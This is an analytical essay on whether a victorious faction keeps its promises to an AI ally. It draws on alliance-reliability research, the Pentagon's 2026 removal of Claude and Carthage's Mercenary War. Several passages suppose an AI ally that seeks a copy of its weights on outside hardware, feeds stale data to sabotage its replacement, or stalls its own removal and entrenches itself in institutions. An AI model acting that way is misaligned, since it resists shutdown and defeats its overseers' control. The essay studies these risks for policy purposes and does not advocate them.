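Some computer programs can solve this problem between themselves. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote a program called FairBot that reads another program's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate too. Two FairBots always cooperate. North's engineers can open the files that make up their AI ally, but they can't tell from them what it will decide, and the AI ally can't read the cabinet's minds.

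The argument is weaker for an AI of roughly human ability, as North is assumed to be. Its proponents accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if their training taught them to talk like honourable people, but they expect this to break down as the systems become much more capable. Redwood Research adds that delayed payment gives an AI a stake in a future where humans are still in control. That works only while the AI ally expects to need humans to get what it was promised, so its own promise becomes less reliable if it grows much more powerful during the war.

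An ally can become more powerful than the faction it helped. In the eighteenth century, the British East India Company offered to help Mir Jafar, who commanded Bengal's forces, become Bengal's ruler. He took the throne, but not long afterwards the company was effectively ruling Bengal. However, *If Anyone Builds It* also notes that many rulers have rewarded even foreign supporters generously.

A demand for an irreversible concession is weak evidence of whether North's AI ally is loyal. An AI that plans to betray North would like a copy of its weights on outside hardware, and so would a loyal one that doubts North's word. North could learn more by offering its ally either 6 units of machine time, delivered as the work gets done, or the deposit in the neutral bank. A loyal ally that wanted only fair compensation would have little reason to refuse. If the ally still insisted on the copy, the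 reason might be that it didn't trust the bank deposit, but North would have good reason to ask what else it wanted the copy for.

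## Does a reputation for abandoning allies restrain a victorious state?

North will probably need help again. If it withholds the 20 units it promised its AI ally for victory, anyone it approaches in the next war may remember. Governments often cite this risk as a reason to stand by their allies, and political scientists have spent decades testing whether it is real. Nearly all of their evidence concerns treaties between states.

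### How much the future has to matter

Suppose North saves *T* by abandoning its ally now and then loses *R* in every later year, because others help it less or charge it more. Economists describe a state's patience with a discount factor, δ, which is the weight it gives to next year compared with this year. A loss of *R* next year counts as δ*R* today, the same loss a year later counts as δ²*R*, and the whole series adds up to δ*R*/(1 − δ). North does better to keep its promise if that sum is at least *T*, which is the same as

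δ ≥ *T*/(*T* + *R*).

If *T* is 20 and *R* is 4, North keeps its word as long as δ is at least 0.83, which means that it discounts the future by no more than *R*/*T*, or 20% a year. Suppose North has beaten its only serious rival and will seldom need allies again, so that *R* falls to 1. The minimum δ rises to 0.95, and the maximum discount rate falls to 5% a year. A government that discounts the future by 10% a year would keep its word in the first case and break it in the second.

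Ministers may also be less patient than their country. If a minister gives next year a weight of 0.95, has a 20% chance of losing office each year and doesn't care what happens after he leaves, his effective discount factor is 0.76. He would then break the promise even if *R* were still 4.

The formula assumes that other parties notice the broken promise, hold it against North forever and have some way to punish North. Research on alliances can test some of these assumptions.

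### How often states keep their alliances

The first statistical studies, which *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023) traces to the 1980s, found that states honoured their alliances in only 27% or 23% of the cases where war tested them. Those studies looked at whether a state had joined its ally's war, but many treaties promise only neutrality or consultation. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) compared each state's conduct with what its treaty required, and found that states honoured their alliances in 74.5% of cases from 1816 to 1945.

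The wording of an agreement can decide whether a state has betrayed its ally. Pakistan belonged to SEATO, a Cold War alliance in South-East Asia, when India attacked it in 1971. But the treaty limited America's duty to cases of communist aggression, so the United States owed Pakistan nothing under SEATO, though a separate 1959 agreement did commit it. North's bargain with its AI ally would have many similar gaps, which North could use to deny that it had broken a promise.

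Later estimates are lower. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the data to 2003 and found that states honoured half of their commitments, and about 41% of defence pacts. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025) found that states honoured about two-thirds of their commitments over two centuries. It also found lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, though a small number of closely related cases accounts for that drop.

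Storm doubts that these numbers measure reliability very well. They cover only alliances that faced a war and leave out any alliance strong enough to prevent one. They also count help only if the ally enters the war. By that standard, the United States has not fulfilled any alliance commitment since 1945, even though most of its alliances have lasted.

The average also hides differences between states. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, again found that states keep about 75% of their commitments. *Previous commitments & future promises* (Kimball and Alatassi, 2009) summarises her results as showing that major powers and non-democracies are more likely to break theirs. Major powers tend to break promises to minor ones, while minor powers mostly keep their promises to major ones.

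Kimball and Alatassi also describe a study by Leeds and Savun of alliances between two states from 1816 to 1989. The rate at which members broke an alliance for their own advantage was 152% higher when either member's military power changed, 128% higher when a member formed a new alliance with an outsider, and 77% higher when a member's political institutions changed. Winning a war could easily bring about all three changes. Another study, of alliances from 1919 to 2001, found that non-democracies were nearly four times as likely to break an alliance after a new leader with a different base of support took over. It found no such effect in democracies. If this human evidence applies to promises made to a machine, North's AI ally would have some reason to trust a democratic government's promise more.

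### What a state pays for breaking one

Most studies of the consequences of abandoning allies ask whether a state that has broken an alliance finds it harder to form another. *The Costs of Reneging* (Gibler, 2008) studied pairs of states and their leaders and found that leaders who had violated earlier alliances were less likely to form new ones. *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* (Crescenzi et al., 2012) used data from 1816 to 2000 and found that a reputation for keeping agreements made a state significantly more likely to join later alliances.

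LeVeck and Narang (2017), in *How International Reputation Matters*, also argue that other states learn little from a violation in hard times, when even a fairly reliable ally might have defaulted. They therefore score each violation partly by how common violations were in the same region. Malta's single violation in 1987 scores 81, and Mali's in 1960 scores 6.

The online appendix to *How International Reputation Matters* covers 4,794 observations, each of one state in one year. A simple count of past violations has little reliable connection with whether a state gains an alliance, but each point on the adjusted score is associated with about 1% lower odds of gaining one. At that rate, Britain's score of 68, for a violation in 1975, would roughly halve its odds, and America's score of 11, for one in 1980, would lower its odds by about a tenth. These estimates are rough because the appendix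 rounds the effect to two decimal places.

In the same model, however, being a major power multiplies a state's odds of gaining an alliance by at least four. On the rounded figures, that outweighs even France's score of 113, the highest listed. A victor that emerges from its war as a major power could therefore break its word and still have more potential allies than a loyal minor state.

The result also gets weaker when the model accounts for outside threats to the state. In that smaller sample of 2,217 observations, the state's score has no clear effect in one of the three versions. A score for the leader alone does show an effect, which fits Gibler's focus on leaders. If a bad reputation belongs partly to a leader, a new government can shed it by replacing that leader.

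The damage to a violator's reputation also fades. In the appendix, the predicted chance of a new alliance falls immediately after a violation and then recovers over about 15 years. If North's yearly loss starts at 4 and shrinks evenly to nothing over 15 years, the threshold for δ rises from 0.83 to about 0.91. If the loss starts at 1, it totals only 8 even without discounting. That is less than the 20 North saves, so concern for its reputation would not make North keep its promise, however patient it is.

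Kimball and Alatassi are the most sceptical of these researchers that states are punished for violating alliances. They took 60 states whose alliances had ended before 1950 and checked which of them formed alliances afterwards. Of the 18 that had violated an alliance, 17 found new allies, compared with 31 of the 42 that had not. This does not show that violating an alliance helps a state find new allies, because the violators probably included more great powers, and the comparison ignores how long each state had to wait and what terms it got.

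A state that abandons its allies may get worse terms in later alliances. Narang and LeVeck show in *International reputation and alliance portfolios* (2019) that states do ally with unreliable partners, but tend to do so in alliances with many members, where one default does less damage. States that have an unreliable partner in a two-member alliance sign more alliances with others as insurance. They also cite work by Mattes, who found that states write more precise treaties with partners that have let others down, and link those treaties to other issues and to joint military bodies. Leppo likewise finds in *Crafting Commitment* that a state's reliability affects how prospective allies negotiate.

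An AI system bargaining with a North known for cheating would probably also ask for more in advance. If it asked for a copy of its weights, North could lose a great deal because of its reputation.

### Does anyone look at the past?

Two well-known books deny that a state's past conduct settles whether others believe its threats and promises. Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) studied crises in the decade before the First World War. He argued that people attribute behaviour they dislike to the other side's character and behaviour they like to its situation. A state will therefore call an ally that deserts it faithless but say that a loyal ally had no choice, so allies easily get a bad reputation and rarely a good one. Daryl Press's *Calculating Credibility* (2005) looked at how German leaders judged Britain and France in the 1930s, and at the crises over Berlin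 and Cuba. He concluded that leaders judged their opponents by current power and interests, and that past conduct made little difference.

If Press is right that later partners look only at what North has to gain at the time, *R* is zero, and North has no reason to keep a promise to its AI ally once it no longer benefits from it. But the two books are mainly about threats against adversaries. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, a reply to the sceptics, argues that looking only at such threats misses other areas where reputation matters, and cites evidence that states seek out partners who have upheld their alliances. It also argues that American leaders in Vietnam and Soviet leaders in Afghanistan sincerely believed they were protecting their reputations.

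That sincerity matters for North whichever side is right, because its ministers will act on how much they think a betrayal would harm North. A cabinet that overestimates the harm would keep its word, while a sceptical one might break it and turn out to have underestimated the harm.

Henry argues in *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence* that US allies may encourage the United States to desert another ally, and even praise the desertion, if they fear a wider war more than being deserted themselves. This challenges the common assumption that failing to defend one ally would damage US alliances everywhere.

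### What leaving Afghanistan cost the United States

American forces fought the Taliban for nearly 20 years alongside an Afghan government that depended on American money and air support. In February 2020 the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban in Doha, promising to withdraw its forces within 14 months. The Afghan government was not a party to it. Kabul fell to the Taliban on 15 August 2021, and the last American troops left two weeks later.

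The Afghan government could not punish the United States for abandoning it, because it had ceased to exist. Other allies had grounds for complaint. The Strategist's *Australia and Japan are stewards of a wavering order* notes that President Biden withdrew without consulting partners who had lost many people in Afghanistan. But one month after Kabul fell, Australia, which had fought in the war, announced a new security pact with the United States and Britain to acquire nuclear-powered submarines. In May 2022 Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO, whose most powerful member is the United States. According to The Strategist, America's core allies are still not hedging against it as many people predict, even though doubts about it have grown much sharper under Trump.

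Russia's invasion of Ukraine explains most of Finland's and Sweden's decision to join NATO, so their joining doesn't show that the withdrawal from Afghanistan left America's reputation unharmed. Some allies clearly wanted more than America's word. IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, points out that after the invasion Biden promised to defend every inch of NATO territory, yet Poland raised its military budget by 60% and asked to host American nuclear weapons. It is hard to say how much, if at all, the withdrawal influenced Poland.

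A local partner may even return to a state that abandoned it. In 1975 the United States dropped its secret support for a Kurdish rebellion in Iraq, and the rebellion collapsed within weeks. Iraqi Kurds had few other powerful friends, and in 2003 they fought on the American side against Saddam Hussein.

Unlike the United States, which was cutting its losses in Afghanistan, North would be taking back a reward from an ally that had helped it win. If LeVeck and Narang's argument about hard times is right, observers would probably judge North more harshly, since a victor can't easily claim that it had no choice.

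### Who would punish a broken promise to an AI?

No dataset of alliances would record North's treatment of its AI ally. These datasets count written agreements signed by official representatives of independent states, and an AI is neither a state nor, under current law, an official of one. Whether North faces any consequences therefore depends on who finds out and whether they care.

Other AI systems are the obvious audience for such a reputation. Developers train language models on large amounts of public text, and journalists, members of parliament and disgruntled officials would all write about how a government treated the AI that won its war. The honesty policies that Redwood Research proposes rely on later AIs learning about them from training data, and a report of a broken promise would reach those AIs just as easily. If North had granted the AI a copy of its weights, that copy could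 also publish the terms of the deal.

But North may have kept the bargain secret, since few governments would want to announce that an AI system they distrust is running their army's supplies. Later AIs would not learn of the promise or the breach. Even if a report got out, North could remove it from its own systems' training data. Developers also test AIs with invented scenarios, so an AI that read about North's betrayal in an instruction or a document might reasonably assume it was another test.

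If later partners have only a one-in-four chance of learning of the betrayal and believing it, North's expected loss falls from 4 a year to 1, and the threshold for δ rises from 0.83 to 0.95. A victor that controls the news could therefore face almost no restraint, even if it needs allies as much as before.

This control also makes it harder for North to get credit for honesty. Suppose a later AI system starts with a 30% belief that North keeps its promises, and then finds no report of a broken one. If nine betrayals in ten would have become public, the clean record raises its belief to 81%. If North suppresses nine in ten, the belief rises only to 32%, which is below the 37.5% at which the AI ally in the earlier example would rely on a promise without an advance.

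North also doesn't control every AI system. It can filter its own engineers' training data but not a foreign developer's, and an AI that can search the internet can look things up for itself. North would probably most need to persuade systems that others built, because it could retrain its own systems more easily than reward them.

It is harder to say whether a later AI would care. A state that hears of a betrayed ally can imagine itself in the ally's place. A new AI system might share nothing with the one North cheated except being an AI, and might not think that this makes their cases alike. Redwood Research thinks it could matter, since AIs may be less inclined to take over if people seem likely to treat them well. They might expect to do better under human control, or they might respond to cooperation for its own sake. This is a conjecture about future systems, and nobody has tested it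 on a system that has read about a real betrayal.

Exposure might also come very late, for instance when far more capable AIs examine the weights and records that Redwood Research wants companies to keep. If North's losses of 4 a year began only after 20 years, the threshold for δ would rise from 0.83 to about 0.94.

Human allies would hear of it sooner, and there seems to be no survey or historical case on how they would react. Henry's argument suggests that many would be relieved. For example, a neighbouring government that had watched North hand its logistics to a misaligned AI would probably be glad to see it switched off. That government would then, by Mercer's reasoning, attribute the broken promise to the circumstances and keep trusting North's promises to people. It might even have refused to cooperate with North until the grants ended, in which case keeping the promise to the AI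 would have damaged North's alliances.

Voters could still punish a minister for cheating an AI ally. Redwood Research expects support for AI rights to become more common, and thinks that moral feeling gives people an additional reason to keep promises to AIs. But voters who felt that way would have to outnumber those who wanted the money spent on housing. An allied country with its own AI ally might also object, because a public betrayal by North could lead that system to demand more in advance.

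People with a stake in the bargain are the most likely to punish North for breaking it. If a neutral bank held the deposit, or well-known foreigners had publicly endorsed the promise, North would be cheating them as well as the AI. They could sue, complain to their governments and refuse to vouch for North again. An AI ally that doubted that anyone would stand up for an AI might therefore ask North to make its promise to people.

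## How hard is it to remove an AI that institutions have come to rely on?

Even a victor that doesn't care about its reputation has to replace the work its AI ally does. If North orders the ally out of military logistics, someone else has to dispatch the convoys the next day. Building a replacement takes longer than withdrawing the ally's authority and logins, so North may prefer to leave the ally running until the replacement is ready.

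The US Department of Defense faced the same problem in 2026, when it removed Anthropic's Claude. The removal took about seven months, most of them during a war, and people still disagree about when parts of it happened.

### What switching costs consist of

Economists call the cost of moving from one supplier to another a switching cost. Paul Klemperer modelled markets with such costs in the 1980s, and he and Joseph Farrell surveyed the field in *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007). In the basic theory, sellers compete hard for new customers, sometimes charging less than their costs, then raise prices once leaving would be expensive. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to let US federal agencies use Claude for a nominal $1, according to *Trump directs US government agencies to stop using Anthropic products* (Judson, Wingrove and Eastland). The theory would predict such an offer, but the offer doesn't show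 that the company planned to charge more later.

Suppose another AI system would run North's logistics for 5 units a year, on a scale where victory is worth 100, and switching to it would cost 12. Over three years the replacement would cost 27 units in total, so North would do better by switching only if its AI ally charged more than 9 a year. The switching cost therefore lets the ally demand up to 4 units a year more than its competitor would charge.

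Switching costs can also keep a dangerous system in place. If North expects the AI ally to do 3 units of harm a year while it stays in charge, and switching costs are 12 units, a government that looks three years ahead will keep the AI because it counts only 9 units of harm, while one that looks five years ahead will count 15 and replace it.

For an AI system, the cost has several parts:

- swapping the model, which means unloading one set of weights and loading another
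- rebuilding the software that connects the model to databases and other programs
- recertifying the changed system as safe and secure
- retraining staff who know the old model's habits
- overcoming users who would rather keep it.

### An order to leave, on the eve of a war

In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. In the second half of that year Palantir, a defence software company, negotiated a deal to use Anthropic's tools in Maven Smart System. Maven is the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, and analysts use it to sort satellite images and drone footage. Claude and other language models then helped with tasks such as identifying possible targets.

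The Pentagon's leaders seem to have noticed almost by accident how much they relied on Claude. After American forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic has described the question as routine, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, worried that the software might refuse a task in the next operation. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that he told a podcast the department was "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

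The Pentagon then wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries, and gave it six months to hand over its services to another provider.

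The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, so the military went to war using a tool it had just been told to give up. A source told CBS News that Claude was mainly used to sift intelligence reports (*Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, estimated that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day, with people still involved in the decisions.

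On 6 March Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, told commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, including from systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Only she could grant exemptions, and only for critical work with no viable alternative. In *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, Alper (2026) quotes Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, who saw the exemptions as a sign of how hard full removal would be. A contractor might not be able to show that its software was free of open-source code that Anthropic had written.

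### Minutes for the model, months for the rest

Loading a different model was the easy part of replacing Anthropic's. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models was simple, and the magazine reported that it takes minutes. Replacements were also available. Within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks. Elon Musk's xAI joined it there, and the Pentagon was working to approve Google's models too.

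The rest of the removal took longer. According to a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times, people in and around the Pentagon expected in March that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. The company had built many of Maven's prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Developers also stood to lose the agents they had made to search large amounts of data. Meanwhile, staff did some of Claude's work by hand in Microsoft Excel.

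One contractor estimated that recertification would take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said it could take 12 to 18 months where a new system replaced an existing one. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

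Kahn also studies automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine more than they should. Staff who had used Claude for months had learned which of its answers to double-check. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. North would face the same risk with its convoys, since a dispatcher who knows that the old system underestimates travel times on mountain roads may also adjust the new system's estimates, even if they are accurate.

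An institution has to find an AI system before it can remove it. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) explains that software companies often build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that an application relies on Claude. The problem resembles North's search for the accounts its AI ally created, except that Anthropic wasn't trying to hide anything.

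The order moved slowly. Hegseth's six-month deadline would have fallen on 27 August. Davies's memo moved it to 2 September, and a nearly identical memo of 2 April moved it to 29 September and dropped the phrase about an unacceptable supply chain risk. The Air Force issued its own order, less than a page long, on 21 May. Its research laboratory wrote to contractors on 9 July, 132 days after Hegseth's announcement, and asked them to finish by 1 September, although some contractors had apparently heard earlier. Each level of the hierarchy seems to have needed time to plan before it could tell the next one.

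Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on a single supplier of language models, according to *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026).

### Users who would rather wait

Many of the people who had to remove Claude didn't want to. One IT contractor told Reuters that career staff hated the decision because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". The contractor also said xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building workflows with Claude. Another official said people were complying because nobody wanted to end their career over it.

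Delay also made sense for anyone who expected the dispute to end. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting on a settlement within six months. Contractors wondered whether to move quickly to a rival or to remove Claude in a way they could reverse.

A unit ordered to replace Claude may expect less work if it delays. Suppose the job takes 100 working days now, or 150 if the unit leaves it until the last minute. If the unit thinks there is a 40% chance that somebody will withdraw the order first, waiting means 90 days of work on average, because there is only a 60% chance it will have to do the 150. It would start at once only if it put the chance of withdrawal below a third. This calculation leaves out any punishment for being late, which would make waiting less attractive and is presumably why threats to careers worked on some people.

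The courts gave users more reason to hope. Anthropic sued in March. By 8 April, a judge in California had blocked the wider government ban, but an appeals court in Washington had declined to suspend the Pentagon's designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The litigation was split between two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws.

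On 27 August, the day the original six months ran out, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the record behind the government's actions "slim". She struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety, and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors cut all ties with the company.

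The appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the possibility that an AI model could shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. The ruling allowed the Pentagon to keep Claude out, but for seven months the people responsible for removing it had not known whether the order would be upheld.

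North's officials would have similar reasons to wait if they thought the cabinet might still reach an agreement with the AI ally. An AI ally that wanted to stay could encourage that belief, perhaps by offering a small concession whenever a deadline approached.

### When did Claude leave Maven?

On 10 September, before the appeals ruling, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models. He said that all the work on Maven and other Palantir systems had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also claimed that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either.

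On Monday 5 October a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". That was 220 days after Hegseth's announcement and 39 days after his original deadline. The official was answering questions the BBC had asked after several people said that the department had still been using Claude the week before, for intelligence gathering and in operations against Iran, and that Claude was part of Maven (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, republished from the BBC).

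Both accounts could be partly true. Palantir may have moved Maven's standard functions to other models in the spring or summer while some units kept their own workflows that still relied on Claude. The BBC's sources include former officials and contractors, whose knowledge of Maven may have been out of date, and they apparently didn't say exactly when anyone last used Claude there. Michael had reason to report quick progress because the appeals court had yet to rule, and the department would have had trouble arguing that Claude was dangerous if it couldn't manage without it.

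The public evidence doesn't settle when Claude left Maven, but the whole removal clearly took months. Kahn thought its length showed that such systems "are not just plug and play". North's minister could tell parliament in good faith that the AI ally is gone while a depot commander is still asking it for routes.

Even the October statement may have been too broad. On 20 November a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he replied, "Not for sort of war activities," and said it was not being used for supply chain work or anything else Anthropic refuses to do. His answer doesn't rule out other uses, though he may just have been speaking loosely on live television. In May he had described Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws, as a separate matter for the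 whole government.

The legal fight also continues. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek's (2026) *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* reports that the government urged the full court on 18 November to refuse. If Anthropic won, the Pentagon might have to reconsider an exclusion it has only just finished carrying out.

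### How far the Pentagon's case applies to North

Removing an AI could take North longer than seven months, because the Pentagon had several advantages that North might lack. The Pentagon's dispute was with a company, which said it wanted a "smooth transition" if the talks failed, and nobody has reported that Claude itself resisted removal. Rival models were also available immediately, whereas a faction that had relied on one AI ally to fight its war might have no other system of similar ability, or might trust the alternatives even less.

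Claude also had a more limited role than North's AI ally. Kahn described it as closer to a chatbot than a free-roaming agent, and it had no connection to weapons. When it disappeared, an analyst had to read more reports, whereas trucks would stop if North's ally disappeared before somebody had taken over dispatching them.

Another difference is that North's AI ally could interfere directly while North tried to replace it. The government had worried that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude, but it dropped the claim that the company could do this after the model was in use. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates. North's AI ally would still be running the logistics system during the replacement, so it could make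 the new system look bad, for example by giving it stale data about fuel stocks.

North could guard against this by running both systems side by side for a few weeks and comparing their plans. But two good planning systems often produce different routes, so a difference wouldn't prove sabotage. North would also need human planners who could judge which route was better.

Removal was also harder for the Pentagon than it might be for North in other ways. The military was fighting while it made the change. Many of its users thought the decision was a mistake, whereas officers in North who had spent two years worrying about their AI ally might welcome its removal. The Pentagon also had a reason to expect reconciliation, since Trump met Anthropic's chief executive twice in the week before the October announcement and praised him afterwards.

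### The bill for Huawei and ZTE

Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) compares Claude's removal with earlier efforts to remove telecoms and cloud suppliers on security grounds, which took months or years. In one of those efforts, the US Congress told the telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), in 2020 to reimburse smaller phone and internet companies for removing equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese manufacturers that American officials feared could help China spy.

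Congress provided $1.9 billion, but the companies asked for about $5.6 billion, of which the FCC accepted about $4.98 billion as reasonable. The FCC could therefore promise most companies only about 40 cents for each dollar of approved cost. Many asked for more time, and the suspect equipment kept carrying calls in the meantime. In December 2024, four years after providing the first money, Congress authorised the missing $3.08 billion.

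The final bill was about 2.6 times the original budget. If North underestimated its 12 units by the same factor, removing its AI ally would cost about 31 units, slightly more than the 30 that the ally's help was worth before subtracting the grants. This is only one case, and it involved engineers climbing masts to replace hardware, so it is a better guide to who causes delays than to the price of replacing software. Congress gave the instruction, but the small companies that had to carry it out had little reason to hurry while they were paying most of the cost. North's ministry of defence could make the same mistake by ordering every depot to drop the AI ally by spring without funding replacements.

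### Offices, legal duties and friends

Pentagon staff consulted Claude for many purposes, but it had no official position and no law required them to consult it. That made it easier to remove than a system with a formal role. An AI system can become more deeply part of an institution once laws, contracts and people's jobs depend on it.

Suppose that after several bridges collapse under heavy trucks, North's wartime parliament passes a law forbidding any convoy to cross a damaged bridge without the AI ally's clearance. The law is sensible, since the ally knows more about the bridges than anyone else. But to remove the ally, North would have to change the law as well as end the contract. Until it does, a depot commander who sends a truck over a damaged bridge on a human engineer's advice is breaking the law. An insurer may refuse to pay for an accident that happens without the clearance, and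 an allied army that uses North's roads may have written the same condition into its own rules. Some of America's allies already use Maven to share intelligence with Washington, so a change to Maven affects more than one government.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and customers. If AI systems take over more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to people, and people will have less power to make them respond. Influence can also spread from one area to another, for example when companies that profit from AI use their money to shape the law. All this can happen without any AI system plotting it, as long as each decision to rely on AI looks reasonable to whoever makes it.

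That argument concerns whole societies over many years, so applying it to a single ministry after a war is an extension. But it suggests why the people who could replace North's AI ally might not be there when North needs them. Suppose North had 400 human logistics planners before the war and loses 15% of those remaining each year, as they retire or find other work. It has 289 after two years of war, and about 177 if it waits three more years before removing the AI ally. The planners who left are also no longer in the ministry to argue for restoring their jobs.

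Meanwhile, more people may gain an interest in keeping the AI ally, such as suppliers whose ordering systems work only with it, officers promoted for using it well, and towns that get their food on time because of it. Claude gained defenders quickly even though it held no official position. Within a week of Hegseth's announcement, former defence officials, including a former head of the CIA, wrote to Congress in protest, and Anthropic said that more than a million people were signing up for Claude each day. Most of these defenders cared about how the government had treated an American company, and few depended on Claude for military work. A town that depended on the AI ally for food would have a more pressing reason to object.

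The law can give those defenders grounds to challenge a removal. Hegseth had to notify Congress of his decision, and *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (Tiron, 2026) reports that he told lawmakers no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Anthropic then disputed that finding in court. If North's law required a similar justification, a supplier or a mayor might go to court on the AI ally's behalf, even if the ally had no legal standing.

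Still, governments have abolished powerful wartime bodies. The United States set up the War Production Board in 1942 to decide which factories could have steel and rubber, and closed it within three months of Japan's surrender. Many businesses wanted to be free of its controls. By contrast, Britain made pubs close in the afternoon during the First World War to keep munitions workers sober, and the rule lasted in England and Wales until 1988.

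North's chances of removing its AI ally may depend on which of these the ally comes to resemble. If it tells farmers where to send their grain, they will probably want it removed as soon as the war ends. If it mainly keeps bread cheap, few people will complain, and a minister who wants to remove it will have to justify doing so.

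## What happened when Carthage tried to pay its soldiers less than it owed them?

Carthage, a trading city near modern Tunis, ruled much of the North African coast in the third century BC. In 241 BC it lost a war of more than twenty years against Rome for control of Sicily, brought its army home, and tried to settle the soldiers' back pay for less than it had promised. Claude did nothing to stop the Pentagon from removing it, but these soldiers went to war with Carthage. The conflict, known as the Mercenary War or Truceless War, nearly destroyed the city. Some historians date its end to 238 BC, while Hoyos (2000), in *Towards a Chronology of the 'Truceless War', 241-237 B.C.*, dates it to 237 BC.

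Nearly everything known about it comes from the Greek historian Polybius, in *The Histories* (1922 translation), who wrote about a century afterwards.

### What Carthage owed

Devereaux (2026), in *Collections*, explains that soldiers of the period usually received money or rations to live on during a campaign, while the army credited their wages to an account and settled it at the end. This avoided carrying large amounts of silver, but it also let the employer delay or withhold the wages. By the time Carthage's soldiers came home they had done all the fighting, so Carthage had little to gain by paying them, just as North would have little to gain by rewarding its AI ally after a victory.

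Carthage was also short of money. The Roman people had rejected the first draft of the peace treaty, raised the indemnity from 2,200 talents of silver to 3,200, and halved the time for paying it to ten years. Carthage owed 1,000 talents of this at once.

No figure for the soldiers' arrears survives. Greek mercenaries usually earned a drachma a day, which would come to about 1,200 talents a year for 20,000 men. Devereaux, disagreeing with Hoyos, thinks Carthage paid much less than the Greek kingdoms did. But even at a third of the Greek rate, three years of arrears would also come to about 1,200 talents.

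### Waiting to bargain

Hamilcar Barca, who had commanded in Sicily, resigned and left the evacuation to an officer called Gisco. Gisco foresaw trouble and shipped the men to Africa in detachments, spacing the sailings so that Carthage could pay each group and send it home before the next one landed.

Carthage kept the men in the city instead. Polybius says it did so because it was short of money and believed the soldiers would give up part of their back pay once they were all there. Its leaders may also have thought one negotiation would be simpler than many. A detachment of a thousand men could hardly have threatened Carthage over its pay, but the delay let the men combine into an army that could.

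The soldiers committed so many offences in the city that the government asked their officers to take them to Sicca, a town about 180 kilometres inland. Each man received a gold coin for his immediate expenses, and they went willingly. They wanted to leave their baggage behind because they expected to return soon for their pay. Carthage feared that they would keep coming back to see their wives and children, so it made them take their families and belongings with them. Polybius counts this as one of Carthage's "two great mistakes"; the other was gathering such a large army in one place without a citizen force to match. The families and belongings would have served as hostages.

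The soldiers had nothing to do at Sicca, and some of them began adding up what Carthage owed them, always in their own favour. They also remembered bonuses that their generals had promised at dangerous moments. Then Hanno, the commander in Africa, arrived and told them that Carthage couldn't meet their claims. He described the city's heavy taxes and general distress, and asked them to give up part of their agreed wages.

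Hanno had never served in Sicily. The men suspected Carthage of deliberately keeping away the generals who had made the promises. Their absence did harm because nobody present could say what they had offered.

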